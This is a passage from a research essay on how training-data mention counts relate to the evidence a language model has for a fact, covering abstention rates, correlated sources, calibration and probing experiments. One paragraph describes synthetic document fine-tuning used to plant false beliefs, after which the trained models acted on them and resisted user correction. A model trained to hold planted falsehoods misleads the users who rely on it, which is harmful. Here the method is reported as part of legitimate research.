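| Tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 declined to answer far more often for the rarer tail entities than for head entities, and it gave fewer wrong answers about them. When it did answer, it was right 63 per cent of the time for head entities and 54 per cent for tail entities. Llama 2-70B declined about as often at every level, so it gave more wrong answers as entities became rarer. When it answered, its accuracy fell from 35 per cent for head entities to 14 per cent for tail entities.

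*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, a 2026 study of how well language models recognise people, found that models often refused when asked about groups of little-known people and almost never refused when asked about famous ones. Some models, however, never refused and wrote a confident biography of anyone.

How often a model declines to answer does not depend only on how much it has learned. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of descriptions of entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 per cent of the entities correctly. Llama described 30 per cent wrongly and declined the rest, while Gemma described 59 per cent wrongly and declined almost none. The rate can also vary within a single model. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities when set to reason briefly and for only 15 when set to reason at length. With longer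 reasoning, its recall rose from 17 to 31 per cent and its precision fell from 71 to 54 per cent. Its training was the same in both cases, so the number of times the entities were mentioned in the training data cannot explain the change.

Refusal rates also do not necessarily fall steadily as mentions increase. *HalluHard* (2026) compared invented artworks and papers with real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models declined more often when the item did not exist. *HalluHard* suggests that real items leave some trace in training and invented ones leave none, which fits the internal familiarity signals that other researchers have found. If so, a handful of mentions may be worse than none, because they are enough to prompt an answer but too few to make it correct. Models still often answer questions about invented items. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about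 100 nonexistent entities, GPT-5.4 produced facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess when they cannot give the right answer, according to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

Abstention rates also vary widely between models on a narrower subject. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, an OpenAI model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 per cent of the time, the Claude models 36 to 49 per cent, the Gemini models about 6 per cent and two other OpenAI models almost never. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, far less than the spread between models.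 A refusal can therefore indicate thin evidence only when compared with how often that model generally refuses on that kind of test.

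## When does a count of training mentions measure evidence?

The accuracy results show that mentions affect what a model learns. Whether a thousand mentions are also a thousand pieces of evidence depends on who wrote them and how the writers knew. A count can summarise a record of coin tosses because every toss bears on the same question, is equally informative and, given the coin's chance of heads, is independent of the others. Mentions in web text often meet none of these conditions.

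Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time. It is four times as likely to assert a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, so its assertion multiplies the odds by 4. If the odds start even, one report raises the probability to 0.8, and a second, independent report raises it to 0.94. If the second source copied the first, the probability stays at 0.8, because the second source would have repeated the first report whether or not the claim was true.

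### Copies and effective sample size

Most sources fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Suppose n sources each estimate a quantity, such as the population of a town. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Independent sources would achieve the same variance with fewer estimates. That smaller number is the effective sample size:

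effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 mentions and r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99.9, or 100.9, so the mentions are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones. Adding more mentions barely raises that number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

| Mentions | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
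| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody has a single r for the web, and the correlation varies between pairs of pages. Web text tends to form clusters, such as a news agency report and its reprints. For example, 1,000 mentions might come from three independent sources, with 900 copies of the first, 90 of the second and 10 of the third. Someone who knew this could weight the three sources equally and have three pieces of evidence. Averaging all 1,000 mentions wastes evidence as well as exaggerating it, because the first source gets 90 per cent of the weight and the result is only as precise as 1.2 independent estimates.

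The same page can also enter a corpus several times. The corpus that Zhang and colleagues indexed contains a separate crawl of the web for each year from 2019 to 2023. The string "Manifesto" occurs between 262,000 and 353,000 times in each crawl, and about 1.5 million times across all five. Many of those occurrences probably come from the same pages, collected again a year later.

A copy adds some evidence if the copyist would have noticed a mistake. For example, an encyclopedia editor who checks a birth date against a parish register before repeating it adds evidence, even if the wording is identical to the source's.

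### Mentions that do not support the claim

Other mentions fail as evidence because of what they assert, or because they assert nothing relevant. Sydney and Australia appear together very often, but few of those passages are about which city is the capital. Kandpal and colleagues found many passages of this kind when they read a sample of the documents they had counted. Stories and fan sites also place Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street many thousands of times, which is strong evidence of what the stories say but not that such a detective lived there.

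Denials belong in a count that stands for Keynes's weight, but they mislead anyone who reads the count as support. Outdated statements are harder to classify. Almaty was the capital of Kazakhstan until 1997, so older pages that call it the capital were correct when written, but they are evidence about an earlier date. When a fact changes, the new answer starts with far fewer mentions than the old one.

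A count of mentions can also miss evidence. If one article gives a composer's year of birth and another gives a painter's, together they show who was older, even if no document mentions both people.

| Passage | Count | Amount of evidence | Log-odds of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion by a new, informed source | +1 | More | Up |
| Denial by a new, informed source | +1 | More | Down |
| Copy made without checking | +1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
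| Novel in which the claim is true | +1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Both names, nothing about the claim | +1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Statement that used to be true | +1 | Slightly more | Slightly up |
| Separate passages that imply the claim | 0 | More | Up |

### What each way of counting misses

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, which can recognise a person under several spellings of a name, but only if the person has an entry in the linker's database. It also works only for named things, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is of little use for the question of who said "I think, therefore I am", where the important part is a phrase.

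An n-gram index, such as the public tool Infini-gram, counts any string of tokens. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used Infini-gram to confirm that 36 documents were absent from a model's training data before teaching the model their contents. An index works better for checking whether an exact text is present than for counting mentions of a fact, because it misses rewordings and translations and picks up unrelated uses of the same words. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' quiz questions begins "Published on Feb 21, 1848" and asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. The fragment "Published on Feb" occurs nearly 13,000 times in the corpus, and all of those occurrences go into the question's average count. The model's tokenizer also splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto", so a single word counts as a string of three tokens.

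Both methods usually search whole documents, but a model trains on sequences of fixed length. If a long document names Dante at the beginning and Florence at the end, the two names may never appear in the same sequence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues therefore reconstructed the training batches of the OLMo models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted a co-occurrence whenever two names fell in the same sequence. Their counts were very close to those for whole documents, with a best-fit slope of 0.94, so splitting documents makes little difference overall. They also cite earlier work that found that co-occurrence is quite an accurate substitute for statements of a fact. The hand check by Kandpal and colleagues suggests a much looser match, at least for quiz questions and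 general web text.

Wikipedia page views are the easiest figure to obtain, but they measure how often people look up a subject rather than how often they write about it. They are a poor guide to training counts for obscure subjects.

None of these methods groups mentions by origin, so a press release and its 500 reprints count as 501 mentions. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, which eliminates many of the reprints but not articles that reword the release.

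### Repetition and rewording

A raw count of mentions might still be a good measure of the evidence a model has taken in if training gave less weight to poor evidence. Copies are the simplest kind of poor evidence to test, because a researcher can invent a fact and control how often and in what form it appears.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with questions about the other half. When each person had one biography with fixed wording, the models could reproduce it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Even a larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times could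 answer hardly any. Giving each person five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6 per cent. Accuracy was 41 per cent when only the wording differed and 70 per cent when only the sentence order did.

The failure apparently arose because the model, trained on a single fixed biography per person, had linked the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and university. A probe could not read the employer from the hidden states until the word just before the employer's name. With varied biographies, the probe could read all six facts almost as soon as the person's name had appeared.

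The five biographies are no better as evidence than the one, because they all come from the same invented record. The improvement came from varied wording, so it doesn't show that training discounts copies. On the web, varied wording often comes from independent authors, so variety and evidence may increase together, but a program that rewrites one article in fifty ways adds variety without adding evidence.

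The effect of repetition also depends on the rest of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers about half of the people into the initial training, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the others, who each had only one biography. Giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had just one. The same number of identical mentions can therefore produce almost no usable knowledge or a great deal, depending on the training data about other people.

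Lee and colleagues tested more complex material: computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the total amount of relevant text constant and varied its form. One version repeated the original documents, another mixed in nine paraphrases, and others used blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that a language model had written from the originals. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model in the setup closest to ordinary pretraining. The test questions and phrases concern facts stated in the originals.

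| Training text | Multiple-choice accuracy | Log-probability of the correct phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | −16.30 |
| Original, repeated | 0.372 | −10.00 |
| Original and paraphrases | 0.375 | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and explanations | 0.403 | −9.56 |
| Explanations only | 0.423 | −11.99 |

Explanations alone improved accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for repetition, although they contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did. Repetition raised the probability of the correct phrase more than explanations alone did. Which text taught the model more therefore depends on whether learning is measured by accuracy or by probability. The amount of evidence was the same throughout, so neither difference reflects it. Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrases help only when the model trains on small batches of text, which may explain why earlier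 experiments disagreed about them.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into training and found that models lost the ability to generalise from them faster when the text was duplicated. The first encounter with a fact also had more effect than later ones. A careful reasoner similarly gives later copies less weight, but diminishing returns would also occur with independent reports, so this pattern is not a sign that training detects copying.

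The effect of a mention also depends on when in pretraining it occurs. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) compared one exposure to new information with ten paraphrased exposures, starting from different points in pretraining. In models near the end of pretraining, the information was less probable after a single exposure than before it, because continued training on other text had more than undone the exposure's effect.

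How much a model learns from repeated mentions of a fact also depends on the unrelated text in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how many bits of factual knowledge a model stores. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the amount stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2, because the model learned without instruction to prioritize marked passages. But the marker showed where the repeated facts were, and it would have worked just as well if those facts had been false.

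### Reliable and unreliable sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models learn more from accurate sources. The experiment used random strings as aliases for famous people, so a definition might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, which stood for two sources. The first stage of training also included questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, and those with the other tag always contradicted them. The second stage introduced definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them, so nothing in the new data showed which definitions were right.

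The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It was greater in larger models and when the tags better predicted accuracy, and it disappeared when the tags didn't predict accuracy. This is evidence that ordinary training can lead a model to discount a source with a bad record, but the discount was only partial. In the first stage, contradictory definitions still lowered accuracy slightly compared with having no definitions, so the model had absorbed some of their content.

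The researchers also trained a probe on the model's hidden states as it read a question about an alias, to identify which tag had appeared in the alias's definition. The probe failed in the standard set-up but succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition. The probe may have missed information that was there, but its failure suggests that a model can learn less from an unreliable source without keeping a readable record of why. If so, a weakly learned fact from an unreliable source might look the same inside the model as a rarely mentioned fact from a reliable one.

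Real text has no such tags, but style can have a similar effect. For each of 1,000 invented people, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote five biographies in one style and five conflicting ones in another. After training on both, LLaMA-2-7B gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel-style version 64 per cent of the time, and than the social media version 61 per cent of the time. It gave well-spelled biographies a higher probability than badly spelled ones 60 per cent of the time. Because the counts on each side were equal, these figures would be 50 per cent if style had no effect.

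Their explanation is that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test it, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and arranged for one group to agree with most of the other biographies. The model then also favoured that group's statements about new people. Judging a source by its agreement with others is sensible if the others are independent, but if they are copies of one another, a newspaper could appear reliable by repeating a widely copied mistake.

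### Errors that agree with one another

When independent sources are wrong, they are usually wrong in different ways, whereas copies repeat the same mistake. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this difference by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

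When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0 per cent of the probability. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave them 48.8 per cent, which amounts to no preference after allowing for the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although correct solutions had a slight advantage over one false rule of a different kind. Correct solutions still received more than their share when random errors outnumbered them. At four errors to one, they made up 20 per cent of the data and received 36 per cent of the probability. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the more common kind of solution. With the false rule supplying 60 per cent of the solutions, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs, rising to 90 per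 cent of pairs when the rule supplied 80 per cent.

These models are small and the subject is arithmetic and algebra, where a correct method can make the right answer predictable. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no such method to learn. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that training corrects for dependence between sources. Training gives some protection against scattered errors, which would partly cancel out anyway, but almost none against a single error repeated many times, where a raw count is most misleading.

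Models also give weight to copies when all the text is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person or thing, one attributed to a government body and the other to a social media user. The models tended to favour the government's table. Repeating the social media table under the same user's name moved their answers towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, enough to reverse the preference. Attributing the second copy to a different user moved them by 34 points, but naming both users as sources of a single table moved them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to the amount of repeated text, whereas a reasoner who cared about independent sources would have ignored the same user's second copy and taken the second user into account in either layout.

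### Text marked as false

A denial contains the same names as an assertion, so only a few small words distinguish the two in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test in which "is" and "is not" replaced the random tags. Models learned the "is" statements better when asked directly for the name behind an alias, but showed no such difference on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where the person lived. The denial seems to have only partly stopped the model from linking the two names.

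Training on many documents that assert a false claim is enough to make a model treat it as true, if the documents carry no warning that it is false. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and train a second model on them. Sutradhar and Roger did this for 25 claims, with 10,000 documents for each, in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). The trained models acted on the false claims when debugging code or estimating quantities, and often continued to assert them when a user objected. They also became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The 10,000 documents for each claim all came from one instruction to write as though the claim were true, so they contained no evidence for it.

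### When the count is too high or too low

Raw frequency works best for comparing facts of the same kind that come from similar sources. If two footballers' birthplaces appear mainly in match reports and sports databases, the rate of copying and the share of irrelevant passages are probably similar for both. The birthplace with ten times as many mentions then probably has more evidence for it, though not ten times as much.

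The count overstates weight most for claims that people enjoy repeating and seldom check, such as a witty remark attributed to Einstein or Churchill. It also overstates weight when two names are linked for reasons unrelated to the claim, as Sydney and Australia are. It understates weight when a claim rests on a few careful, independent sources. A town's population that appears in one census table and one independent survey might be better supported than a quotation on 50,000 websites. The count also understates support for facts that follow from many other facts.

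The effective sample size gives a rough idea of how much a count of mentions can overstate the evidence. With a correlation of 0.1 between sources, going from 100 mentions to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 9.2 to 9.9. But the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model kept rising steadily up to about 10,000 relevant documents. If real sources are anywhere near that strongly correlated, most of the improvement after the first hundred documents came from repeated training on the same evidence.

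## What would show that a model represents weight separately from probability?

Each additional mention of a fact usually makes it more probable, so an internal signal that tracks the number of mentions will normally track probability too. Suppose k independent sources assert a claim and none denies it. If we treat each assertion like a coin landing heads and start with a uniform prior, Laplace's rule gives the claim a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 0.67 after 1 mention, 0.92 after 10 and 0.999 after 1,000. The odds are then k + 1 to 1, so the log-odds are log(k + 1). A probe that predicts the logarithm of training frequency from a model's hidden states may therefore have picked up only the log-odds of the answer, which the model needs anyway. Most facts in quiz collections, such as Dante's birthplace, have this problem because few writers dispute them.

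### Crossing share and number

Probability can vary independently of the number of sources only where sources disagree. A researcher could invent several thousand people and write documents in which separate sources state each person's birthplace, varying the number of sources and the share that name the same town. The remaining sources would all name one other town. The table shows what Laplace's rule gives in each of the four cells.

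| Sources naming the first town | Probability of the first town | Pseudo-count | Probability after ten more sources name the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.833 | 12 | 0.455 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.899 | 1,002 | 0.890 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.500 | 12 | 0.273 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.500 | 1,002 | 0.495 |

If a model represents weight separately from probability, one signal should differ between the 90 per cent and 50 per cent cells, and another should differ between ten sources and a thousand, whatever share of them supports the claim. A signal that measured only the number of supporting mentions would be higher for 900 of 1,000 than for 500 of 1,000, although Keynes's weight is the same for both.

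The evenly split cells make the cleaner comparison. Under Laplace's rule, which assumes a uniform prior, 9 of 10 gives a probability of 0.833 and 900 of 1,000 gives 0.899, because ten sources pull the estimate less far from one half. Using 834 of 1,000 instead would match the 0.833 exactly. But a trained model may not follow Laplace's rule. Ten documents may affect the model so little that it relies on how common each town is as a birthplace. The researcher therefore has to measure the model's probabilities after training and compare people who match on both the probability of the first town and the probability of the rival town.

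It would also help to control for how familiar each name is, since a person with 1,000 birthplace reports is named more often than a person with ten. Each person with ten reports should therefore get another 990 documents about something else, such as their career. A second control would give some people 1,000 reports that all derive from ten sources. A signal that tracks evidence would be similar for these people and those with ten reports, while a signal that tracks exposure would be similar for these people and those with 1,000 independent reports.

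### Why one probability is not enough

A model can give an answer a low probability because it lacks the fact or because there are many good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that Gemma-3-12B's uncertainty scores for correct answers to questions that have several overlap with its scores for wrong answers.

Even when a question has only two possible answers, a single probability doesn't determine the weight. In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) compare two agents who both give tails a probability of 1/3. One is certain that the coin's chance of heads is 2/3. The other thinks that the coin always lands the same way, and gives a probability of 2/3 to always heads and 1/3 to always tails. They agree about any single toss, but the first gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27 and the second gives it 1/3. Savage's reply to Popper relied on the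 same difference.

Two linked predictions are enough to calculate a pseudo-count if the belief has the form of a beta distribution. Let m be the probability of a success on the first trial, and q the probability of a success on the second trial given a success on the first. If the pseudo-count is N, the belief is worth Nm successes in N trials. One more success makes that Nm + 1 in N + 1, so

q = (Nm + 1)/(N + 1).

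Solving for N gives

N = (1 − q)/(q − m).

If m is 0.5 and q is 0.538, N is 0.462/0.038, or about 12, as for coin A. If q is instead 0.5005, N is 0.4995/0.0005, or 999, which differs from coin B's 1,002 only because of rounding. Wen and colleagues' two agents are the extreme cases. The agent who is certain of the coin's chance has q equal to m, so N is infinite. The agent who thinks the coin always lands the same way has q equal to 1, so N is zero.

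The formula works much better for small weights than for large ones. Raising q by 0.001 changes the estimate for coin A from 12 to 11.8, but the estimate for coin B from about 1,000 to 332. Lowering coin B's q by 0.001 makes the result negative. If rewording the question shifts a model's probabilities by a percentage point, the formula could still distinguish two observations from ten, but not 1,000 from 10,000.

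It also depends on the beta assumption. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows that k independent answers to each question determine only the first k moments of the distribution of chances. Two answers therefore determine the distribution's mean and spread, but do not determine the rest of its shape. For example, someone who thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.361 or 0.639 has the same m and q as the owner of coin A. After ten tails, however, the probability of heads falls to 0.36 for this person and to 0.27 for coin A's owner.

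Their main example shows why one answer per input, however many inputs there are, cannot distinguish ambiguous cases from clear cases that the model cannot tell apart. A model cannot tell the X-rays in a large group apart, so it gives each patient a 50 per cent chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the scans clearly call for a cast and half clearly do not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both situations produce an even split. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on half of the scans in the first situation and on none in the second.

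### Training a model to predict pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this idea. They train a model on two independent answers to each question, and it learns to predict the second after seeing the first. They compare this to letting a student copy from a neighbour, which doesn't help a student who already knows the answer. How much the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second therefore shows how much the model had left to learn.

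Their standard for success is second-order calibration. Ordinary calibration requires a model's probabilities to be right only on average across each group of inputs it cannot distinguish. A second-order calibrated model also correctly estimates how much the true probabilities vary within that group. For example, a model that gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of heads should estimate a variance of zero if it identifies the coin as fair, but a positive variance if it cannot determine whether the coin favours heads or tails.

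Johnson and colleagues proved that a model meets this standard exactly when its predictions about pairs of answers are calibrated in the ordinary sense. The variance is then m(q − m). For coin A, this is 0.5 × 0.0385, or 0.019, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.139 given earlier. The beta assumption is needed only to convert the variance to a pseudo-count.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The models predicted what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare each model's variance estimate with its actual squared error. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture.

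| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks gave the same variance on both tasks, although their error nearly tripled. Pair prediction came much closer, especially with SNGP, a design that already improves ordinary uncertainty estimates. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the epinet, an add-on to a standard network, and argues that joint predictions can separate real ambiguity from a shortage of data, which single predictions cannot do.

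A second experiment is closer to the question of training frequency. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often than later ones. The model had learned that the 236th digit is 8. It gave "That is 8" a probability of only 1.9 per cent, because there were many other true things to say, and this did not change after it saw the statement once. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5 per cent for that digit, which rose to 4.8 per cent after it saw the statement once. The first probabilities alone would rank the guess above the known fact. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the ratio m/q, which ranks them correctly, at 0.99 for the fact and 0.53 for the guess.

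If a model's pair predictions are calibrated, such statements are false at a rate of at most 1 − m/q. This limit held for most statements about pi, but some ratios were above 1, which should be impossible, and a few malformed sentences had ratios in the thousands. The researchers therefore recommend rejecting any answer whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

This experiment has the same confound, because every statement about a digit was true and the common digits were also the ones the model could answer about confidently. It also doesn't show what ordinary language models do. Johnson and colleagues' model learned to respond to a first answer because its training data consisted of pairs of independent answers to the same prompt, which a web corpus rarely contains.

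Comparing several models needs no paired data. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measure how far separately trained models disagree. Models trained from different random starting points might well give different birthplaces for an obscure botanist but the same capital for Australia. However, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as a widely copied mistake. In their small character-level models, disagreement also changed little once the training data exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter, whereas evidential weight should keep growing with new evidence. Even if disagreement did track weight, it would be a property of the group, and no single model would have to represent weight.

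### Does pretraining reward keeping track of weight?

One reason to expect an ordinary model to represent weight is that pretraining scores its predictions token by token across whole documents, which penalises reacting too much or too little to what a document has already stated. Earlier statements in a document help predict later ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analysed 71,274 mentions of events in news articles, of which 2.1 per cent were labelled "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore improve its predictions by estimating how reliable the document is. When a document contradicts a familiar fact, the model must predict whether the rest will follow the document or the wider corpus.

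Wen and colleagues give a more general argument about learners that see outcomes one at a time and keep only their current parameters. They prove that if such a learner's predictions of single outcomes stay close enough to ideal over a long run, its parameters must retain nearly all the information in the past data about the joint pattern of future outcomes. For example, a learner that stores only "0.5" for coins A and B cannot adjust both estimates correctly after the next toss. Training a language model also updates parameters step by step without keeping the text, so a near-ideal model would have to store something like weight.

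That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem allows a learner to lose more information the worse its predictions are, and language models are far from ideal learners of rare facts. The theorem also concerns a model's parameters, which can hold a trace that affects how later training changes the model without that trace appearing in the hidden states when someone asks a question.

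Next-token training can at least teach a model to respond differently to new evidence when its starting probabilities are equal. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on made-up yes-or-no questions. One kind of question had a fixed answer, and the other got a new random answer every time. The first digit of each question marked its kind, and some prompts included an earlier copy of the question with its answer. In the examples they show, the model began near 50 per cent for both kinds. Seeing an answer once made the model more likely to repeat it for a fixed question but not for a random one, so q, in the terms used above, rose above m only for fixed questions.

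The same researchers then tried this on real text. They took a smaller model's uncertainty to be lack of knowledge where a larger model was nearly certain of the next token, and took the text to be open-ended where the larger model was also uncertain. They showed the smaller model its prompt with a candidate token filled in, followed by the prompt again, and measured how certain it became. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, this separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the smaller model's original uncertainty. The AUROC fell to 0.56 without a marker between the two copies to signal a new document. The method did little better than guessing on the Pythia models.

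The case against a separate representation of weight starts from the fact that scoring one outcome at a time does not reward a model for distinguishing claims that have the same probability but different amounts of evidence. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model that reports a distribution of chances epistemically calibrated if, for every distribution it reports, the outcome occurs with a frequency equal to the distribution's mean. Hoarau proves that the spread of such a model's distribution carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. Among claims with a probability of 0.6, those with two sources behind them should be true 60 per cent of the time, and so should those with a thousand.

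Given this result, the finding by Ni and colleagues that counts help to predict errors is not evidence that the model represents weight. If counts distinguish right answers from wrong ones at the same probability, then the probability was too high for some facts and too low for others, and counts are useful for correcting it.

Predicting whole documents does favor a model that represents weight, but often only slightly. Suppose half of all matters are like coin A and half like coin B, and a model that ignores weight uses the same compromise probability for both. On the second toss, using 0.519 instead of 0.538 or 0.5005 adds about 0.0007 to an average penalty of 0.69, measured with natural logarithms. After ten tails the extra penalty is about 0.026, but documents rarely contain ten independent reports of someone's birthplace. When a document mentions a birthplace twice, the second mention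 usually repeats the first, whether the fact is famous or obscure, because the same author wrote both.

Li and colleagues propose that models don't store a count even of the evidence in the prompt, but estimate it from the text each time they answer. For a fact learned in pretraining, there is no such text to use. The arguments on both sides allow that a model's parameters may encode weight, but don't make it likely that its hidden states hold a usable measure of it, so experiments have to settle the question.

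### Four tests of increasing strength

The weakest evidence would be an internal signal that predicts training frequency among claims to which the model gives the same probability. A test for this could follow Ahdritz and colleagues' work on LLaMA, although they were looking for missing knowledge, not frequency. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states to separate missing knowledge from open-ended text. They selected tokens for which the 7-billion-parameter model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four to eight equally likely options, and balanced the two classes by the preceding token so that the probe could not rely on cues such as a full stop. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the best cut-off on the model's uncertainty. The probe, trained on Wikipedia, still reached 0.82 on computer code.

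A test for weight would replace their labels with counts of mentions. Matching on a single measured probability would not be enough, because the measurement may be noisy, for instance if the model divides its probability between different wordings of the answer. A probe might then recover the model's credence more accurately than the measurement does, and so predict frequency at a fixed measured probability without any separate signal for weight. Averaging over several wordings reduces this problem, and using evenly split sources removes most of it, because the true credence is then unrelated to the count.

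A signal that passes could still be part of the model's estimate of truth, so the next test is whether researchers can read it separately. A truth signal should reverse between "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its denial, while a weight signal should stay the same, because Keynes's weight is equal for a claim and its denial. Popular misconceptions should score high on weight and low on truth, and obscure facts should do the opposite. A probe trained to predict counts from true statements alone should also rank false statements correctly by count. It should respond to the particular fact, so the name of a famous person's primary school should score low if almost nobody has written about it.

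A probe may read information that the model doesn't use, so the third test is to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. Researchers can add a vector to the hidden states as the model runs, such as the average difference between the hidden states for often and rarely mentioned facts of equal probability. If the vector carries weight, the model's first answer should keep its probability, but the model should become less inclined to hedge or to look the fact up, and q should move closer to m. If the first probability changes too, the vector has altered the credence. A random vector of the same length serves as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues tried to add weight to beliefs about a coin in a similar way, but the attempt failed.

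The strongest test is whether the signal governs how far the model revises a belief. Suppose that a model gives a town a probability of 0.5 and then reads ten independent reports that name the rival town. In the beta model, the pseudo-count is

N = 10 × new probability / (old probability − new probability).

The weight of a belief can be estimated from how far its probability falls after contrary evidence. Under beta-binomial updating, if ten contrary observations lower a probability from 0.5 to 0.273, the belief had the weight of 12 earlier observations. A fall to only 0.495 implies about 1,000. If a signal inside the model represents weight, then among beliefs that start at the same probability, those with a stronger signal should fall less after the same evidence. Raising the signal artificially should make the same belief fall less, and lowering it should make it fall more.

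Resistance to revision would not be enough, because a model that had learned never to contradict its first answer would appear to have unlimited evidence for everything. The same signal must control revision and rise with the number of independent mentions. A model might also revise its beliefs as a careful reasoner would and still fail the probing tests, if the difference between ten sources and a thousand is spread across the network in a form that no simple probe can detect.

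## Can the number of training mentions be recovered from a trained model?

Each of the four tests needs a signal inside the model that rises with the number of mentions. Training leaves traces in a model's parameters, and researchers have tried to estimate the counts from these traces. They can roughly estimate how common a name or a word is in the training data. They have had much less success estimating how many passages link a particular subject to a particular object, a number that is closer to the amount of evidence for a fact.

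### A straight-line version of the model

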